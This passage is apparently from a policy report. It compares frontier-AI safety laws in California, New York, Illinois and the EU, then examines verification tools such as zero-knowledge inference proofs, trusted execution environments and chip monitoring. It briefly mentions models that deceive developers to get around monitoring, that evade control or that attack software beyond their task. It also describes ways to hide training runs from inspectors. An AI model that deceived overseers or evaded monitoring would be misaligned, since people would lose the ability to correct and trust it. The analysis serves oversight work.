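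The framework covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Pledges on bias or privacy therefore remain voluntary.

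Other parts of SB 53 set fixed duties. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. This requirement would have helped settle the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as an experimental model three weeks before publishing its model card. SB 53 has no exception for experimental models as such. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a company could hardly rely on that exclusion for a product open to the general public.

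SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a large developer is following its framework. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the state does not have to show that the statement could have influenced a customer. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

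### A company can weaken its policy and then obey it

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model only if the model attempts unauthorised attacks in fewer than 1% of test runs. Its next model does so in 3% of runs. The developer raises the limit to 5%, releases the model and publishes the new framework with its reasons. The developer has complied with its policy, but the public has lost the protection the old policy offered.

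SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to give advance notice, so a new version could apparently be in use for almost a month before the public sees it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since the company commits to publishing a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

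A developer may also keep its most demanding promises outside the document the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy. Two months later it removed the general promise to pause from that policy. A court might not accept the distinction, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. But even if the policy counted as a statutory framework, Anthropic could have changed it by publishing the new version and its reasons, which it did.

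The wording of a framework can also make a breach hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against loss of control that OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, but that the wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A developer that writes its own legal duty can benefit from such ambiguities, unless a court reads them against the developer.

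There is still a good argument for letting developers write the policy, since tests that legislators fixed in 2025 might not suit the models of 2027. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes no framework also risks a penalty, where previously it risked only criticism. While a framework is in force, the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on it.

A company that wants its pledges to be believed could also use SB 53 to bind itself. Its framework could promise 90 days' public notice of any change, including a change to the notice period itself. If the company released a model under a weaker policy during those 90 days, it would violate its framework, and the state could seek a penalty. This is close to what Schelling meant by commitment, because the company would have exposed itself to a penalty for changing its mind. SB 53 does not require developers to make such a promise.

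### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original bill was stricter. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies allowed. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some force, since a developer cannot easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But the amendments replaced the rule with duties modelled on California's instead of defining "unreasonable" more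 precisely.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act also allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

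The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's rules on changing a framework and on false statements almost word for word. But New York goes further in three ways:

1. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
2. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.
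3. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will carry out the act. It can issue regulations and may consider adding further reporting requirements.

New York's office may prove the most important of these. It will be a permanent team whose job is to oversee frontier developers, whereas the California officials who receive reports also handle earthquakes and wildfires. The team could learn to spot a weak framework, but the act doesn't expressly let it reject one.

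### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

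The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not become compulsory until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same date in 2028. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit works as follows:

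1. Each year, a large developer hires a third party with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require it to read them on site or restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.
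4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

A breach of the developer's framework is therefore more likely to be discovered in Illinois than in California or New York. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's industrial plants did when their auditors filed many false reports. State officials have an express right only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they, like the public, may have to trust the auditor about the redacted parts.

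The audit also measures compliance with the act, not the safety of the models. If a developer had raised its limit from 1% to 5% before a release, an auditor would have to report that the developer had complied with its framework. The auditor could mention the change, but the act does not require an opinion on whether the new limit was wise.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The companies may want a rule that also binds their rivals, since otherwise one developer could pay for a thorough audit while the others avoid the expense. They may also have expected the law to require little beyond what they had already promised.

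### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act defines the duties itself. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

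The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A provider cannot escape these duties by rewriting its policy. If it raised its limit for unauthorised attacks to 5%, the European Commission could still decide that it had failed to mitigate the risk. But the act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

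The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. It is separate from the 2026 code on marking AI content. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must normally involve independent external evaluators, and they must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model when they put it on the market.

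The code also requires signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, and signatories again define the levels of risk themselves. But they must justify those levels to the AI Office, which can read the unredacted framework. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

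Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused in July 2025. As with the marking code, a company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show this by other means. A signatory that later withdrew would lose a convenient way to show compliance but would still have to comply, which is the main legal difference between the code and an ordinary pledge.

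The table compares the rules for the developers with the heaviest duties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus an annual audit | Evaluate models, mitigate systemic risks, secure models |
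| Changing the policy | Publish the new version and reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Code: new version to the AI Office within five business days |
| False statements | Banned if material, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as California | Same as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
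| Whistleblowers | Protections in the act | None in the act | Protections in the act | EU whistleblower directive |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
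| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025 (older models: 2027); fines from 2 August 2026 |

New York and Illinois have copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, California's reporting duty did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The EU code, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

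### What employees may report, and to whom

A company's duty to follow its framework is hard to enforce if only its staff know about a breach. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Failing to follow a framework is a violation, so an employee who reports such a failure can qualify for protection.

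If a company dismisses such an employee, the employee can sue. Private citizens otherwise have no right to sue under the act, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The employee must first show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak.

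Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have two large gaps. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or an engineer on another team who discovers a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also cover only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, which leaves out outside auditors and journalists. The protections would not cover an OpenAI researcher who told METR about a breach, although METR might be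 the outsider best able to understand it.

Illinois has similar rules but leaves out California's provisions on the burden of proof and emergency court orders. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report illegal or dangerous practices to their employer or a public body. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in limited circumstances, people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on their report.

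Adding auditors to California's list would be a simple improvement. Companies may object that auditors are private organisations and could leak trade secrets, but the law could limit the protection to auditors the company has hired under a duty of confidence.

### Are the penalties large enough?

Suppose that the developer in the earlier example, which gains $100 million by skipping a round of tests and has a one-half chance of being punished, has a turnover of $20 billion. Only a penalty above $200 million would deter it. The table applies the highest EU fine and the highest state penalty for a first violation:

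| | EU | California, New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $600 million | $1 million |
| Share of turnover | 3% | 0.005% |
| Average penalty at a one-half chance | $300 million | $500,000 |
| Average result of the breach for the developer | $200 million loss | $99.5 million gain |

The EU's fine would deter the breach if the chance of punishment exceeded one in six. The state penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if punishment were certain, because the developer would still be $99 million ahead. If the chance of punishment were one in two, the state penalty would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000. New York's original penalty of $10 million would not have deterred the breach either.

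These figures leave out repeated violations. SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. A developer that ignores its framework for six months might have committed one violation, one per day or one per model. Penalties of $1 million each would deter the breach in the example only if there were more than 200 violations. In New York and Illinois, where penalties for later violations can reach $3 million, it would take 68 violations, because the penalties for 67 would total $199 million.

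A court order can cost a developer more than a penalty. SB 53 provides only for penalties against developers, but its duties add to those under other laws. California could therefore treat a breach as an unlawful practice under its Unfair Competition Law and ask a court for an injunction. If the injunction delayed a model that would earn $300 million a month by one month, the developer would lose 300 times the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The European Commission can go further and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

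However, every penalty in the table is a maximum. Enforcers must consider how serious the breach was, and a first EU fine might be far below 3%. A frontier developer might also gain much more than $100 million from a breach. If it gained $1 billion, even a guaranteed fine of $600 million would be too small to deter it.

One advantage of the weak state penalties is that they give companies little reason to promise less in their frameworks to avoid liability. But they are also too small to make companies keep expensive promises. Raising penalties would work better if the law also specified the minimum a framework must contain, as the EU has partly done.

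SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish a basic report on each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but if one with revenue of $400 million lied about its model, the state would have to use another law against it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and fine providers that refuse access or give misleading answers. By early December it did not appear to have announced a fine or a formal decision against any provider under these rules. It may have sent requests for information, which it does not have to announce. Four months is a short time to investigate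 a large company, so the lack of a fine shows little about how strict the Commission will be.

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 either. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws, although SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months when he sued. This choice is consistent with the act's weak penalties and narrow reporting duty.

The public has little other information, because incident reports and employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised, combined information, so they may show how often developers report problems but not which developer broke a pledge. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's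 a year after that.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which aimed to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

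Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer selling the same model across the country should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. A federal agency could also use classified information about threats, which state officials may not have.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. After Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which originally included third-party audits, Wiener accepted a weaker law to get one passed.

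The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is not very convincing for these three. They share most of their definitions and much of their wording, and a developer can meet both incident-reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. All three states can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois will treat compliance with federal rules as compliance with its whole act if those rules include comparable audits. But the laws could diverge as New York's office issues regulations and other states pass their own versions.

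If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would become voluntary again, except where federal deception law or EU law applied. A federal law could instead impose stronger duties. The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would require audits and assessments based on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to do the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). No state law described here gives an official that power.

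Bills in the Senate made little progress that autumn. In September a Republican objection blocked a bill on mandatory safety reviews by the Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Such an objection prevents quick passage by unanimous consent but does not show how a majority would have voted.

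The arguments are clearer in the debate on another bill, which would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into advanced models. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He argued that people must be able to stop a system that becomes uncontrollable, and he would have let the companies decide whether to use the mechanism. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected this as further delay.

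A bill could address Paul's reasonable worry about scope by covering only models above a computing threshold, as the state laws do. His case for waiting is weaker for mandatory reviews than for a technical requirement such as a kill switch, because reviews help a government learn about the technology. Opponents could still reply that mandatory reviews would slow American companies before anyone had shown that the tests were good enough to justify the delay.

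House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

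## How can rival companies and states check one another without exposing secrets?

A national law can stop companies in one country from undercutting one another, but it does not bind their rivals abroad, and no court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement on AI. Each side would have to check for itself whether the other was complying. If both promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, each would want to send inspectors into the other's data centres. But inspectors who could read the code, data and model weights there could also steal them.

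Rival companies have a similar problem. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on how advanced its rivals are and how well they control their risks, and it usually cannot see either. Companies can at least hire the same auditor or sign contracts that a court will enforce, although an agreement to slow down may break competition law. But none of them wants to show a competitor how it trains its models.

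Four tools could let a company or state prove a claim to a rival while keeping most of its secrets: published hashes, zero-knowledge proofs, trusted execution environments, and monitoring of chips and data centres.

### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A company can use a hash to fix a document in time without publishing it:

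1. The company adds a long random string to the document and calculates the hash of the two together.
2. It publishes the hash.
3. Later, it gives the document and the random string to an auditor, a court or the public.
4. They calculate the hash again. If it matches the published one, the company has not changed the document in the meantime.

The random string prevents guessing. If a company published the hash of the word "yes" without the string, anyone could identify the word by hashing "yes" and "no" and comparing the results.

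Anthropic could publish a hash of the private version of each Risk Report. An investigator who later obtained a report could then verify that it was the version METR had read. AISI could publish a hash of its secret test scenarios before a developer submitted a model, then reveal the scenarios after retiring them. This would prove that AISI had not changed the test to suit the model.

Publishing a hash takes little effort, but it does not show that the document is true or complete, and it does not force the company to reveal anything later. A company could also publish hashes of two contradictory documents and later reveal only the convenient one, so observers need to know what each hash is for.

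### Proving which model wrote a reply

A company can also publish a hash of a model's weights. This identifies an exact version of the model but does not prove that customers get their answers from that version. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dishonest provider that replaces an expensive model with a weaker, cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof could rule this out without revealing the weights.

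Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. A customer can pick a random column of numbers r, calculate A × (B × r), and compare the result with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method of multiplying A and B takes a billion multiplications, but the check takes only three million. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the numbers so that the customer learns nothing about the model's weights.

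On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions presented a prototype called FlashProve. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures:

1. The provider creates a commitment to the weights, which identifies them as a hash does but can also support proofs. This takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. Customers download the commitment, a 6.5 MB file.
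2. The provider runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated output. One H100, a chip widely used for AI, can process about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB.
3. The customer checks the proof, which takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Proving that a reply came from the right model took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is too much computing to prove every reply, but a provider could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the computing required. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1% of its replies, 1,000 random proofs would have only about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of missing every wrong reply. The customer would have to choose the sample after receiving the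 replies, because otherwise the provider could use the right model only for the sampled replies.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to a record of every step of the computation, and the customer asks to see a few random steps. Each check is weaker than a full proof, but customers can repeat it. If one check had a 10% chance of catching a false computation, 30 independent checks would have a 96% chance. This may be enough for an audit if the provider faces a penalty.

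Anthropic publicly promised to develop a prototype of provable inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. Anyone can confirm that it kept this promise, because the code for the prototype, FlashProve, is public. But the promise covered only a prototype, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

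### What FlashProve leaves unproved

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes several gaps in what FlashProve verifies. By default, a proof covers only the single token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not verify that the provider chose among the likely tokens at random as promised, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as complete.

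FlashProve also uses different arithmetic. Companies normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests a chip handles at once. FlashProve needs exactly one correct result, so it uses an integer version of the model. In tests on two sets of text, the top-ranked tokens of the integer version and the ordinary model differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. A provider that wanted to prove its replies exactly would therefore have to serve the integer version to its customers.

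Solberg developed Sable, a similar system, at around the same time as FlashProve, so he has an interest in pointing out FlashProve's limits. He is also open about Sable's. Sable can prove a whole reply, including the random choices, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents on a model with 32 billion parameters. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is best suited to models whose weights are already public.

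Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove that replies came from a given model even when it runs in the ordinary way, with rounded decimals and random sampling. This would remove FlashProve's main practical limitation. But one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song acknowledges that he has not finished showing that this version exposes no secrets.

Researchers also want to prove how a company trained a model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work for frontier models. They want the proofs to add less than 10% to the cost of training, since a developer is unlikely to accept a system that doubles it.

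### A correct computation can still be dangerous

Even a perfect proof shows only which computation ran. A customer could be certain that a reply came from GPT-6 Astra, but that would not make Astra any less likely to attack software outside the scope of its task.

The proof is more useful when someone has also tested the model. AISI could record the commitment to the weights it tested, and customers could check the replies they receive against the same commitment. They would then know that they were using the tested model, although this would not make the test more reliable.

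A proof about one reply also reveals nothing about the provider's other computers, so a company could prove every reply it sends and still train a forbidden model in another building. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". They could help with a rule about which models a company may offer, but verifying a limit on training requires an account of all the chips that could be used to break it.

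### Audits inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment lets two parties run a program on secret data without showing the data to each other. Suppose the United States wants to test a Chinese model with a set of secret questions:

1. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
2. A protected chip loads the program and calculates its hash.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides can check the signature to confirm which program is running.
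4. China sends the encrypted weights and the United States sends the encrypted questions. Only the protected part of the chip can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and releases nothing but the agreed result, such as a score.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose this method for evaluations between states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. China could also run its deployed models in protected chips, so that both sides could check that the deployed weights matched those it had submitted for evaluation.

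This method takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the program normally. Developers also have their own reasons to build such systems. The security company Irregular worked with Anthropic on a design that would use them to protect model weights and users' data.

However, both sides have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company can deny its customers but a state has in its own data centres. With a stolen key, the state could sign a false statement about which program had run. China might also suspect that the US government had persuaded an American manufacturer to build in a secret weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn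 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### How visible is a large training run?

Because a state can hide a computation more easily than a large building, many proposals start by looking for the machines. Consider a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the limit in the imagined agreement. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed is

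5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 160,000.

If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs about 225 megawatts, which is roughly what 190,000 American homes use on average. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4.8 billion.

A project of this size is hard to hide in one place. The operator needs a large connection to the power grid or its own power station. Satellites can photograph the construction and detect the heat from the cooling equipment. Only a few companies can make the chips it needs in large numbers, so their sales records would show a big order. Many employees would also know about the project, and one of them might reveal it.

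The operator can make the run less visible by spreading it over several sites, taking longer or finding a more efficient way to train:

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at one site | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 90 days at 32 sites | 5,000 per site | 7 MW per site |
| 360 days at one site | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| 90 days at one site, with a method that needs a quarter of the operations | 40,000 | 56 MW |
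| 360 days at one site, with the same efficient method | 10,000 | 14 MW |

A 7-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres. Spreading the work across sites slows training, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data and connections between cities are slower than those within a building. But researchers keep finding ways to reduce this traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that might hide a large training run by splitting it across sites of 5,000 chips, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

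Efficiency causes a different problem. The efficient run in the table uses 1.25 × 10^26 operations, only slightly above the limit. With a little more progress, a developer could train an equally capable model without breaking the agreement. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and to do so each would have to guess how efficient the other's secret methods had become.

### Accounting for the chips

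Scher and Thiergart consider three things that states might want to verify about each other. Their report describes several methods for each, but most of them needed years of research in 2024:

| Goal | Possible methods | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Find out where the AI chips are | Inspectors count chips and install cameras, or chips report their own location | Inspectors need access; someone could steal a chip's key and fake its location |
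| Show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run | Records of what each chip does, repeated computations, limits on connections between chips | No facility that both sides trust; distributed training; methods that a state could fool |
| Show that an evaluation is authentic | Tests in trusted execution environments | Chips that may not withstand attacks by states; immature evaluations |

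One proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a state can split one training run across many small data centres. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres from the server.

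Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator can keep a record of what each one does. If a country has declared one million chips, they provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. The 90-day run in the example needs about 350 million of those, or 4%, so inspectors must account for more than 96% of the chips' time to rule out such a run.

Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the work. If 4% of the recorded work were false, repeating 100 randomly chosen pieces of equal size would give them about a 98% chance of finding at least one false piece. But they would need the code and data, so both countries would have to trust the facility where the work was repeated, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

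Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, which mostly send and receive text. A country could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but wouldn't need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

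They also see promise in small secure processors that sit next to AI chips, record samples of the chips' memory and destroy themselves if tampered with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

Researchers have since proposed more detailed designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes hashing all the data that enter or leave a group of chips, so that a protected facility could later check them against the operator's declarations. A gateway would block messages hidden in the timing of signals. The design uses optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable, so that the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. He presents it as a working draft and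 asks specialists to point out mistakes.

Whistleblowers and interviews could expose activities that no device would detect. Scher and Thiergart think both methods are likely to work for many kinds of agreement. They may work less well in countries where employees risk prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

Limits on how states use AI can be even harder to verify than limits on training. Harack (2025) gives the example of mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons, where detailed regulation would meet severe political resistance (*Verification for International AI Governance*). A drone needs only a few chips, and an army will not let a rival examine its software.

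### Could states verify a slowdown today?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower development and for tools to pace it. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that these tools are not ready. He thinks states that agreed to pause training now would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work. He describes himself as a non-expert who relied heavily on AI for his research, but his conclusion is consistent with the early state of the 2026 designs.

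A crude pause that shuts down whole data centres is easier to verify than a precise limit, because a data centre that is off uses almost no power. But it would also stop the work of hospitals, businesses and scientists who depend on AI, so governments would be reluctant to agree to it and tempted to end it early. Better verification tools would make an agreement less disruptive. However, a government that trusted its inspectors to catch a hidden training run could agree to a pause and give up its lead, when the other side had found a way to deceive them.

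Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that states could verify many agreements even at short notice, given strong political will. Physical access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre, count its chips and cut its cables does not need a secure processor on every chip. But rival governments are unlikely to grant that much access unless they are already very worried about AI.

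### What states have promised

Governments have made much weaker promises to one another than companies have made to the public. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The United States and China signed, but the declaration set no limits that either could break. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the joint statement at the French summit in February 2025. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is specific, but neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify it.

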